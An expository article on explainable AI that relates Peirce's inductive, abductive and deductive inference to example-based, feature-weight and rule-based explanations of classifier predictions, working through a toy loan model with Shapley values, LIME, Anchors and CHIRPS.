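# Inductive, Abductive and Deductive Explanations of Machine-Learning Outputs

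## Three forms of inference and the explanations named after them

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts things into categories after learning from examples that people have already categorized. Each thing it sorts, such as a photograph, a loan application or a restaurant review, is an *instance*. The program receives each instance as a set of *features*, which are measurable properties such as an applicant's income, the words in a review or the brightness of each pixel in an image. The category it outputs is called its *prediction*, even when it has nothing to do with the future. For example, a program that reads a handwritten digit as a 7 has predicted a 7.

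Many classifiers combine thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell why they made a particular prediction by reading those numbers. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) build methods that attach an explanation to a prediction, so that the doctor or lender who receives it has more than the answer alone. An *inductive* explanation shows similar cases with their labels. An *abductive* explanation marks the features that most influenced the prediction, for instance by colouring part of an image. A *deductive* explanation states a rule, or reasons, from which the prediction should follow.

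The terms "inductive", "abductive" and "deductive" come from the logic of Charles Sanders Peirce, and here they name the step of reasoning that the system leaves to the person. Someone shown three similar cases still has to work out what they have in common, while someone shown a rule only has to decide whether to believe it. Which kind of explanation helps people decide better is hard to predict, and experiments comparing them have had different results for different tasks.

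### Rule, case and result

Before the American philosopher and logician Peirce (1839–1914), logicians commonly divided arguments into deductive ones, whose conclusions follow necessarily, and inductive ones, whose conclusions are only probable. Around 1865, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he began to hold that there were two quite different kinds of probable argument. He reached this view by rearranging the sentences of a standard valid argument.

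Peirce's best-known illustration, from his 1878 paper *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* in *Popular Science Monthly*, is a bag of beans. It uses three statements, which he called the *rule* (all the beans from this bag are white), the *case* (these beans are from this bag) and the *result* (these beans are white). Any two can serve as premises for the third.

Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, which must be true if the rule and the case are true. Someone who knows that the bag holds only white beans, and has just taken a handful from it, can be sure of their colour without looking.

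Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule. This time the person does not know what the bag holds, takes out a handful of beans, sees that they are all white, and concludes that every bean in the bag is white. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, since a black bean may still be in the bag. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the handful and on how the person drew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for Peirce, induction was at its core an argument from a *random* sample to the population. If the person had deliberately picked white beans, the handful would be almost no evidence about the rest of the bag.

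Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. Peirce imagined entering a room with several bags of different beans and a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds a bag that contains only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. The guess is plausible, but an unopened bag could also hold white beans, or somebody could have brought the handful from the kitchen. Peirce thought abduction was generally a weak kind of argument and induction a much stronger one, because induction extends a fact to more facts of the same sort, while abduction infers a fact of another sort, often one that nobody can observe. Another of his examples is an anonymous note on a torn sheet of paper. Searchers look in a suspect's desk, to which only the suspect has had access, and find a piece of paper whose torn edge fits the note exactly. By induction, they can conclude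 that the two edges also match in small irregularities nobody has checked yet. Concluding that the suspect wrote the note requires abduction and is riskier, because it infers a different sort of fact.

Unlike deductive inferences, inductive and abductive inferences can fail when new information arrives, even if all the old information remains true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a row and whom somebody has now seen jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, the inference no longer looks good, although the row and the jogging still happened. Abduction has a second weakness of its own, because the reasoner compares only the explanations that have come to mind, and the winner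 may be, in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot".

Deduction gives a certain conclusion only when the rule has no exceptions. If two-thirds of the beans in the bag are white, a person who draws one can conclude that it is probably white. Peirce still counted this as a statistical kind of deduction, though the bean might not be white. Rules about classifiers often hold for most, but not all, of the instances they cover, and a "deductive" explanation based on such a rule cannot be more certain than the rule itself.

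In 1878 Peirce called the third form "hypothesis". In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he called it "abduction" and said that the 1878 paper had correctly distinguished the three forms. He also admitted that in a later study he had become so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was peculiar to abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes a looser form in his later writings. Someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to *suspect* that the hypothesis is true. Testing comes afterwards. Most philosophers today use the word for the bolder step of accepting a hypothesis because it is the best explanation available. The XAI studies described here lean towards this newer use.

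### What each kind of explanation leaves to the user

The idea of applying the three forms of inference to classifiers came from Cau, Spano and Tintarev (2020), in *Considerations for Applying Logical Reasoning to Explain Neural Network Outputs*, a workshop paper about neural networks, which are large classifiers loosely modelled on networks of brain cells. They sorted explanations in the existing literature by which of the three forms of reasoning each presented to people. The fullest statement of the scheme is in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), which the same three researchers wrote with Hanna Hauptmann. For their definitions they rely on *Abductive and Inductive Reasoning*, a chapter by Flach and Kakas (2000) on how those two forms of reasoning relate and how one system might combine them.

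Peirce's case becomes the *cause* and his result becomes the *effect*, while the rule keeps its name. In all three styles the effect is the classifier's prediction, which the user sees on the screen. The styles differ in whether the system also displays the cause and the rule. Cau and colleagues call a component explicit if the interface shows it and implicit if users have to supply it from their own understanding.

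When a program reads a scrawled digit as a 7, an inductive explanation shows the user a few similar handwritten digits that are also labelled 7. The examples are the cause, the prediction is the effect, and the user has to infer the rule that connects them by looking at what the examples share. The rule might be "a horizontal bar with a slanting stroke below it makes a 7", but the system doesn't display it. Similarly, if the program classifies a restaurant review as negative, the system displays a similar review with the label "negative", and the user works out which property of the two texts led to the classification.

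For the same image of a 7, an abductive explanation colours the parts that counted most towards the prediction. Cau and colleagues treat the prediction as the effect and the colouring as an implicit rule, because it gives the user only an intuition of the weights inside the network. The user must choose the cause by deciding which coloured stroke was significant. In a review, the explanation marks words instead. If it marks "cold", "waiter" and "never", the user may suppose that the food was cold, that the waiter was cold, or that the reviewer is never coming back. The marks fit all three readings, so the user has to infer a cause, much as Peirce did when looking at the beans on the table.

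A deductive explanation explicitly states the cause, the rule and the effect. For an image classified as a 7, it lists the reasons, such as a flat top, a single slanting stroke and no closed loop, and states how they lead to a 7. The user does not have to infer any missing part and, according to Cau and colleagues, only decides whether the explanation deserves trust.

| Style | Cause | Effect | Rule | Left to the user |
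|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Similar cases, on display | The prediction | Absent | Finding the general pattern |
| Abductive | Absent | The prediction | A hint, in the form of marks or weights | Picking the likeliest reason |
| Deductive | Stated reasons | The prediction | Stated | Deciding whether to believe it |

The match with Peirce is loosest in the bottom row. A person who reasons deductively about beans draws the result, and this is the whole of the work. Here the system has drawn it already. So a deductive explanation asks for less inference than the others and for more trust, and its user can go wrong in a way that has little to do with logic, by accepting a rule that is tidy and false. Inductive explanations have a weak point too, and it is the one about the random sample. The method picks the cases on display *because* they resemble the instance. They can suggest a pattern,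 but they are a poor guide to how often the pattern fails. (How a program finds similar cases, computes weights or extracts a rule is easiest to follow in a small model with few features, such as one that decides on loans.)

In 2020, Cau and colleagues looked at how researchers had been testing explanations on people and found that the abductive style was the most common, although the researchers had used it without intending to. A team with a new way of highlighting images would show participants its highlights next to those of an older method and ask which were better. Picking the best highlight means choosing among candidate explanations, which is abduction. Cau and colleagues suggest that the style may have become the default because it balances the technical difficulty of producing an explanation with its effectiveness, but nobody has tested this. A good part of the older evidence on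 whether "explanations" help people is therefore evidence about highlights.

The same paper shows how to convert an abductive explanation into each of the other two styles. Experimenters can therefore show all participants the same instances and predictions, vary only the explanations, and attribute differences in participants' decisions to them. The control is imperfect because a set of similar cases contains information that a coloured image does not, regardless of the style of reasoning each calls for. Direct comparisons of the styles were still scarce. *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, a second study from 2023, by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, identifies only a few earlier experiments relevant to the styles, and the two it describes compared examples with rules but did not include highlights.

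### How the model behaves and whether it is right

"The user works out the rule" could refer to either of two rules. One is about the model, which calls an image a 7 when it has a bar and a slanting stroke. The other is about the world, where people who write a bar and a slanting stroke mean a 7. With a good classifier, the two rules mostly agree. They differ exactly where the classifier makes a mistake, which is also where a user most needs help.

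Suppose the scrawl is really a 1 with a long flag at the top. A highlight over the flag may accurately show what moved the program towards 7. A user who sees it can correctly infer that the program output 7 because of the flag, but would be wrong to infer that the digit is a 7. The stated rule has the same problem, because a prediction can follow logically from a rule that describes the program correctly and still be false.

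Unlike highlights, similar cases give direct evidence about the correct label, because their own labels usually come from people and not from the program. If the examples nearest to the scrawl include several 1s, the user has a reason to doubt the prediction. But a method that displays only examples from the predicted class will never show those 1s, so its display will look like support whether or not the prediction is right.

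Even the narrower inference, from an explanation to the model's behaviour, is harder than it seems. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants learned from highlighted images some of the features a network was sensitive to, but the highlighting helped them very little to predict its output on new images.

### What experimenters ask people to do, and how they score it

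The two kinds of inference call for two kinds of experiment. In a *proxy task*, participants predict what the model will answer, or where it will change its answer. In an *actual task* (some papers write "real task"), they see the model's prediction and its explanation but make the decision themselves, and may ignore both. Cau and colleagues take this distinction, and the main objection to proxy tasks, from earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants asked to predict the model attend to the model and its explanation, while those asked to read a digit attend mostly to the digit, so findings from proxy tasks may not carry over to people doing real work. The objection seems sound for anyone who wants to know whether explanations improve decisions, but proxy tasks remain the natural test for someone who wants to understand the model itself, such as an engineer looking for faults.

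Actual tasks have two basic scores. *Task performance* is how often the participant's final decision is correct, and *agreement* is how often that decision matches the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Both scores are based on what participants do, unlike ratings of trust, confidence or preference, which are self-reported.

Neither score means much until the experimenter separates the instances on which the model was right from those on which it was wrong. *Overreliance* is following the model's prediction when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which Cau and colleagues, in the second 2023 study, call appropriate trust. Let *p* be the share of instances that the model gets right, *a* the participant's rate of agreement on those, and *b* the rate of agreement on the rest, so that *b* measures overreliance.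 If there are only two possible answers, then

agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

task performance = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Two hypothetical users, Anna and Ben, work with a model that is right on 80 instances out of 100. Anna follows it 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so *a* and *b* are both 0.8. Her agreement is 80% and her task performance is 68%, below the 80% she would get by always following the model. Ben follows it on 76 of the 80 correct predictions and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so his agreement is 81% and his task performance is 91%. An experimenter who reported only overall agreement would see almost no difference between them, even though Ben uses the model well and Anna follows it just as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

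The formula for task performance holds for choices between two options, such as approving or refusing a loan. With ten digits to choose from, it gives only an upper limit, because someone who correctly rejects a 7 may still answer 4 when the writer meant 1.

The results also depend on *p*, which the experimenter chooses. Researchers who want to study errors often include far more wrong predictions than the model would make in ordinary use. If half the predictions are wrong, a participant who always follows the model scores 50% on a two-way choice, compared with 80% with the model above. An explanation that makes people more compliant will therefore look harmful in an experiment with many errors and helpful in one with few, even if it affects people identically in both. This makes it risky to compare raw task performance across studies. It is safer to compare how often participants agree with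 right predictions and, separately, how often they agree with wrong ones.

In both of their 2023 studies, Cau and colleagues also report a measure called "reliance", which records the part of the screen participants relied on when deciding (the instance itself, the prediction or the explanation). Despite the similar name, it is not the counterpart of overreliance. For example, a person can rely mainly on the instance and still agree with the model every time.

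## One loan refusal explained by examples, by feature weights and by a rule

The three styles are easiest to compare on a model small enough to write out in full. A hypothetical lender records whether each applicant has a steady income, a clean credit record and low debt, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its model approves the loan if at least two of the three answers are 1. There are eight possible kinds of applicant, or *profiles*.

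| Steady income | Clean record | Low debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

One applicant has a steady income, a past default and high debt. Her profile is (1,0,0), in the order of the table, and the model refuses her. She and the loan officer see the refusal and one explanation, but not the table. The reader can check anything they infer about the model against the table's eight rows.

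### Two past refusals

Most systems find similar cases by *nearest-neighbour retrieval*. The program measures the distance between the applicant and every case on file, then displays the closest few. For yes-or-no answers, the simplest distance is the number of answers that differ between two cases. For quantities such as income, someone also has to decide how large a gap counts as much as one missed payment, and that choice affects which cases are displayed.

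Three profiles differ from (1,0,0) in a single answer: (0,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The model refuses (0,0,0) and approves the other two. If the file holds one case of each profile, the retriever will explain the refusal of (1,0,0) by showing one refusal and two approvals. A user who followed the majority of these examples would expect the model to approve the loan.

This is a failure of *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. It happens because the retriever is a separate program that counts differences, while the model's decision depends on whether the answers add up to two. Cau and colleagues also used a separate retriever in their stock-trading study. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, predicted whether a price would rise, and a nearest-neighbour program picked three similar past days. They acknowledge that the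 selection had "no binding with the prediction model", though the technique is common in the field. Beside each past day they showed the forest's own prediction for that day. Unlike labels assigned by people, these predictions are not independent evidence that the model is right.

One remedy is to retrieve examples according to what influenced the model's prediction. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) pairs a neural network with a retriever that works on the same data. The retriever compares *contributions*, which are the activities of the network's neurons multiplied by the strength of each neuron's connection to the predicted class, rather than raw inputs or neuron activity alone. It therefore finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons. In the paper's farming example, a system forecasts 23 tons of grass for the coming week. When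 the farmer asks why, the system cites a week two years earlier that had similar weather and fertilizer use and yielded 22.5 tons.

A cruder remedy is to show only cases that received the same decision. The refusal nearest to our applicant is (0,0,0). The next nearest are (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which each differ from the applicant in two features. Suppose the program breaks the tie in favour of (0,0,1), so the applicant sees (0,0,0) and (0,0,1).

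She now has to infer by induction what the cases have in common. Her income differs from theirs, and one of them had low debt, so the only feature all three share is a past default. The obvious rule is that any default means refusal. That rule is false, because the model approves (1,0,1), an applicant with a default, a steady income and low debt. If the tie had gone the other way, the retriever would have shown (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the obvious rule would have been that high debt means refusal. That is also false, since the model approves (1,1,0). The retriever's arbitrary tie-break therefore affects which wrong idea she gets of what to fix.

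A model of this kind assigns approve or refuse to each of eight profiles, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The applicant knows the decisions for three profiles, her own and the two given as examples. The other five decisions are unknown, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible models. Exactly half of those models approve any given profile she has not seen, so logic alone gives her no reason to expect one decision over the other.

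If she also assumes that a better answer never hurts an applicant, only 11 of the 32 models remain. They still include "any default means refusal" and a model that refuses everybody, both of which are false. Better examples would help her more than further assumptions. If the system also showed her the two approved neighbours, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), only 3 of the 11 models would remain, and neither false rule would be among them.

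The approved neighbours also serve as *counterfactual explanations*, changed versions of the input that would have received a different prediction, because each differs from her in one answer. From (1,0,1) she can see that she would have got the loan with low debt. A display limited to similar refusals would leave out these approved cases, from which she could have learned the most. Keane and colleagues also describe "semi-factual" explanations, which show a change that would make no difference. The refused case (0,0,0) is one. It differs from her only in income, so her steady income did not affect this decision.

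### A weight for each answer

An abductive explanation of the same refusal assigns a number to each of her three answers. A standard way to compute these numbers uses the *Shapley value* from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its SHAP method on this value, treating the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

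Let *N* be the set of all *n* features and *S* a set of features whose values are already known. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output over the profiles that match the applicant on *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The difference on the right is the change in the average when feature *i* becomes known after the features in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

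For the loan, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the eight profiles are assumed to be equally likely. With nothing known about the applicant, the average output, called the *baseline*, is 0.5, because the model approves four of the eight profiles. Her steady income raises the average to 0.75, since the model approves three of the four profiles with a steady income. Her default then lowers it to 0.5, and her high debt lowers it to 0. In this order, income contributes +1/4, the record −1/4 and debt −1/2. If debt comes before the record, those two contributions swap. No order is more correct than another, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all six orders.

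| Order in which the answers become known | Income | Record | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, debt | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, debt, record | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Record, income, debt | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Record, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Debt, income, record | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Debt, record, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+1/6** | **−1/3** | **−1/3** |

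The three values add up to −0.5, which is the model's output of 0 minus the baseline of 0.5. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive weights that have this property and also give a missing feature no weight and never lower a feature's weight when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, from eight sets for three features to more than a billion for thirty, so in practice software estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

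The weights could also improve the retrieval of examples. If the retriever compares profiles by their Shapley values instead of their raw answers, (0,0,0) becomes the single closest profile to the applicant's, instead of tying with two approved ones. Keane and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale with a neural network.

The weights show the loan officer that the default and the debt counted equally against the applicant (−1/3 each), and that her income counted half as much in her favor (+1/6). The officer still has to pick the likeliest reason for the refusal, and can't choose between the default and the debt because their weights are tied. The weights also don't show that either a clean record or low debt would have been enough to change the decision.

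Suppose a stricter lender approves only applicants with all three advantages. Its baseline is 1/8, and the same calculation for the same applicant gives +1/24, −1/12 and −1/12, each a quarter of the earlier value. On a bar chart scaled to its longest bar, the two explanations would look identical, even though paying down her debt would be enough for approval at the first lender and the stricter one would also require a clean record.

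Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make this objection with a similar case in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. If the two most important features in a refusal are income and loan amount, the customer cannot tell whether changing one would win approval, whether she must change both, or whether changing both would still fail. They propose giving her a set of inputs that would reverse the decision if changed, leaving out any that are unnecessary. Our applicant has two such sets, one containing only her record and the other only her debt. Her income is in neither, though its weight is not zero. Fernández-Loría et al. point out that a feature can have a large weight and still make no difference to the decision, because the weight describes the model's score and the decision depends on which side of a threshold the score falls.

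The weights also depend on which profiles she is compared with, even when her file and the model stay the same. The baseline above came from all eight profiles. If the lender instead compares her with one approved applicant, (1,1,0), they differ only in their records, so her default receives the full weight of −1. If the lender compares her with (1,0,1), her debt receives the full weight.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same shift in simulated credit-bureau data. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the delinquency contributed most to her poor score. When she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their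 credit on average, her use of credit contributed most. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them of their right to those reasons. The official guidance describes ways of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. It seems that a lender could follow the guidance with either comparison and give a different main reason for the same refusal.

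Even when everybody agrees on the comparison group, the weights depend on how the calculation fills in missing features. Suppose that in this lender's town, everyone with a past default has high debt and everyone with a clean record has low debt, while half of each group has a steady income. Given only the applicant's default, the calculation can either infer her high debt or fill in debt as if it were unrelated to default. Inferring it gives income a weight of 0, because in this town income never changes anybody's outcome. Filling it in independently gives income a weight of +1/12, because the model does use income, and income would change the outcome for a combination of default history and debt that no real applicant has. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model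 or about the population. A different choice performed better in each of their two applications, credit risk and biological discovery.

#### LIME and Grad-CAM

Other methods produce weights that look similar but mean something different. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by removing words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients.

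The coefficients can depend heavily on how fast a profile's influence drops with distance from the applicant. Fitting a linear model to all eight loan profiles, with equal influence, gives income, record and debt a coefficient of 0.5 each. It also gives our applicant a score of 0.25, although the real model's output for her is 0. Fitting only the applicant and the three profiles one step away gives an exact fit, with coefficients of 0, 1 and 1. A reader can tell from these coefficients that repairing either the record or the debt would be enough, but only if the reader knows that the fit was limited to those four profiles. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. Lundberg and Lee later proved that LIME's procedure recovers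 the Shapley values under one particular weighting of the copies, which is not the weighting LIME uses.

Grad-CAM works only on neural networks that process images, or on similar networks, and needs access to their internals. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last layer that still records where things are in the image. This layer consists of many small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. The method calculates how much a change in each grid would affect the score for a class, such as "dog", adds up the grids in those proportions, and lays the result over the picture as a heat map. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper mentions. It also leaves out everything that counted against the class, because the method sets negative values to zero. A display of our refusal on the same principle would mark the default and the debt but leave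 the steady income blank, so the user would not learn that anything had counted in favour of the applicant.

### A rule with no exceptions

A deductive explanation of the refusal could be the rule "if the applicant has a past default and high debt, refuse". Coverage and precision measure how good such a rule is. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions, and *precision* is the share of those cases that get the stated prediction. Two of the eight profiles, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), have both a past default and high debt, and the model refuses both, so the rule has 25% coverage and 100% precision.

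With this rule, the applicant can be certain that the model refuses everyone who shares her two faults, whatever their income. (Some logicians who study machine learning call this kind of guarantee an "abductive" explanation, a confusing second use of the word.) The rule doesn't cover the other six profiles, so it doesn't imply that avoiding one of the faults is enough to get the loan. It would be enough for her, but not for someone without a steady income, because the model also refuses (0,1,0) and (0,0,1).

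Every rule that could explain her refusal uses some selection of her own three answers, so there are only eight candidates.

| Conditions for "refuse" | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| Steady income | 50% | 25% |
| Past default | 50% | 75% |
| High debt | 50% | 75% |
| Steady income and past default | 25% | 50% |
| Steady income and high debt | 25% | 50% |
| Past default and high debt | 25% | 100% |
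| All three | 12.5% | 100% |

The last rule is perfectly precise but useless, because it describes only this applicant. A search has to find a rule that is precise enough and also covers other applicants.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which they set at 95%. Their search starts from the rule with no conditions, tries adding each of the applicant's answers separately, and estimates the precision of each resulting rule. "Past default" and "high debt" have the highest precision, 75%, but neither reaches the threshold, so the search adds another condition to them and arrives at "past default and high debt". The search keeps several promising rules at each step, ten in their experiments, so that it doesn't depend on a single early choice that may turn out badly.

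A real model has too many possible inputs to tabulate precision like this. Anchors estimates it by generating cases that meet a rule's conditions and running the model on them. It runs more trials for rules that are hard to tell apart, and stops when the best rule meets the precision threshold with enough statistical confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on data from Lending Club, a personal-loan website, to predict late payment or default. One rule was that a FICO score (the common American credit score) of 649 or less means a bad loan. Another was that a score between 649 and 699 and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 together mean a good loan. Over all such rules for this model, precision on new data averaged 99.3% and coverage 28.4%, close to the figures for our toy rule.

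Easy cases get short rules. In another dataset, the model gave a 57% probability that a certain man earned more than $50,000 a year, so almost any change to his details would have flipped the prediction. The rule for him had nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country. It was precise and applied to almost nobody else, and about the only thing a reader could learn from it was that the case was a close call. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME's weights may be more useful there. (In their user study, people who had seen anchors predicted models' answers on new cases more precisely than people who had seen LIME's weights.)

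CHIRPS (Hatwell, Gaber and Azad, 2020), the method behind the rules in Cau and colleagues' stock-trading study, was designed for random forests and takes its conditions from the trees inside the model. In each tree, an applicant follows a path of yes-or-no questions, such as "is debt above $20,000?", and the tree votes according to where the path ends. CHIRPS keeps only the paths from trees that voted with the majority and finds the questions that recur most often in them. It adds these to a rule one at a time as long as they improve it. It then reports the rule's precision and coverage on the historical data, and a "contrast" figure for each condition, which shows how far precision drops when that condition is switched out.

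Replacing the past default in our rule with a clean record would cut the rule's precision from 100% to 50%, because the model refuses (0,1,0) and approves (1,1,0). The applicant can infer from this that a clean record sometimes leads to approval, but not whether it would in her case.

Hatwell and colleagues found that a search guided only by precision tends to produce rules that cover a single case. They instead used a measure they call *stability*, which is the number of covered cases that match the prediction, divided by the number of covered cases plus the number of classes. With two classes, a rule that covers 21 cases, 20 of which match, scores 20/23, or 87%. Adding a condition that narrows the rule to one matching case raises precision from 95% to 100% but lowers stability to 1/3, or 33%, so the search keeps the broader rule.

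#### Rules with exceptions

The system displays its prediction along with the rule, so the applicant knows what the model decided about her even if the rule's precision is below 100%. If the rule were "past default, so refuse", with 75% precision, the missing 25% would mean that something the rule leaves out also mattered, and that the rule would sometimes fail for other applicants. A loan officer who used it to predict the model's decisions on other applicants with a default would be right 75% of the time if all profiles were equally common, but would not know which predictions were wrong.

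Two such rules can also contradict each other. The rule "steady income, so approve" is 75% precise too, and could have explained an earlier approval if the threshold were that low. Our applicant meets the conditions of both rules. Ribeiro and colleagues expect conflicts to be rare at a threshold of 95%, and suggest raising the threshold further when one occurs.

Hatwell and colleagues print one rule for a prediction that somebody earns no more than $50,000 a year. It applies to people who have a low capital gain, are not husbands and have a limited education. The rule covers 39.4% of the historical cases and is right about 97.3% of them, so a user can rely on it for most people who fit. Another rule explains why a model predicted that a released prisoner would reoffend. Its only condition is that the person is not white, and it matches the model's predictions in 50% of the cases it covers.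 This rule is too imprecise to support deductions about the next person, but it is a valuable warning about the model, and Hatwell and colleagues use it to argue for re-examining the data and every stage of training.

Precision also depends on which cases went into the estimate. "Past default, so refuse" fails only for (1,0,1). If that profile made up one in fifty of the applicants with a default, the rule's precision would be 98%, comfortably above the Anchors threshold. The system would then present as a rule the same false generalization that the two past refusals suggested. The rule would be wrong for the applicants for whom accuracy matters most, those with a default whom the model would approve.

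Some researchers have responded by insisting on rules without exceptions. *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021) presents LionForests, whose rules are always valid for the forest they describe but are longer as a result. *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest* (2022) compares methods on tasks where each case can have several labels. A version of LionForests had perfect precision and the longest rules. CHIRPS had the shortest rules and the highest coverage on every dataset, with precision slightly below that of Anchors. For one label, CHIRPS returned a rule with no conditions, which gives no explanation because it applies to every case.

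### From the refusal to the right decision

| Explanation of the refusal | What the user may conclude about the model | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cases (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) | It refuses these two profiles, and income made no difference to the applicant's refusal | Its decisions on the other five profiles |
| Weights +1/6, −1/3, −1/3 | The default and the debt counted against her equally, and her income counted for her | Whether mending one fault would be enough |
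| "Past default and high debt, so refuse" | It refuses everyone with both faults | Its decisions on everyone else |

Every entry in the table is about the model, but the loan officer has to decide whether to lend. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the model's answer. Its standard is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the model together do better than either alone.

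Their main illustration is a maze. The model answers whether there is a way through, and its explanation is a path drawn on the maze. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can check a drawn one by following it with a finger, so a user can accept the good answers quickly and spend her effort on the rest. The check works in only one direction, since a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no way through. If the question were which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them would hardly help, because the user would still have to find paths to the other two.

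A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if a person can check its explanations. Fok and Weld imagine a task with a thousand possible answers, a person who gets 80% right alone, and a model that gets 10% right but always gives an explanation she can check. She accepts the model's answer when it is correct and otherwise works out her own, so her accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Loan decisions are not like this, and according to Fok and Weld, neither are most of the tasks researchers have studied. They list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers and judge that the explanations allowed verification in only five, such as solving mazes and answering trivia questions. People achieved complementary performance in all five. They did not achieve it in 21 of the other 24, including one on lending. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when given only the model's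 answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

They give two reasons why feature weights in particular seldom help. First, the model may be wrong for a plausible reason. A default and high debt are sensible grounds for refusing an applicant, even one who would have repaid in full. Second, a correct decision may rest on a bad reason. If the weights showed that the model had refused the applicant because of her postcode, the loan officer would be justified in distrusting it, but would then have to assess the application from scratch, and the refusal might still turn out to be correct.

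Feature weights are better at exposing a model that nobody should use. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper describes a classifier that told messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words including "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a good reason to rebuild the classifier, but it doesn't show what any particular message is about.

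Fok and Weld also conclude that fidelity matters less for a single decision than people tend to assume. All the explanations of our refusal could be perfectly faithful to the model without helping anyone check whether the refusal was right. Conversely, a path drawn through a maze is just as easy to check if the program found it another way. This seems correct for the loan officer, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know how the model really works.

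None of the explanations shows that the applicant would default. The model's refusal may not even be a prediction that she would. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough, so a decision combines the chance of default with costs and profits. The past refusals don't show whether those applicants would have defaulted, because the lender never gave them any money. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that lenders usually see repayment only on the accounts they open.

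The weights describe how much each feature contributes to a score, which can differ from what the feature reveals about default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure what a feature reveals by calculating how much the odds of default change when the lender learns one more fact, given everything else on file. A fact that raises the probability of default from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. If the file records the same missed payment twice, neither record adds information given the other, even though the missed payment is informative and the model may give weight to both records. The rule doesn't measure what a feature reveals about default either, since it can match the model's decisions with 100% precision even when the model is wrong about half of its applicants.

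If the system instead showed the officer fifty people with the same profile who had received loans, and forty had repaid, she would have evidence about the decision, though not proof. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree, which makes their argument more convincing than if they had divided explanations strictly into those that verify and those that are useless.

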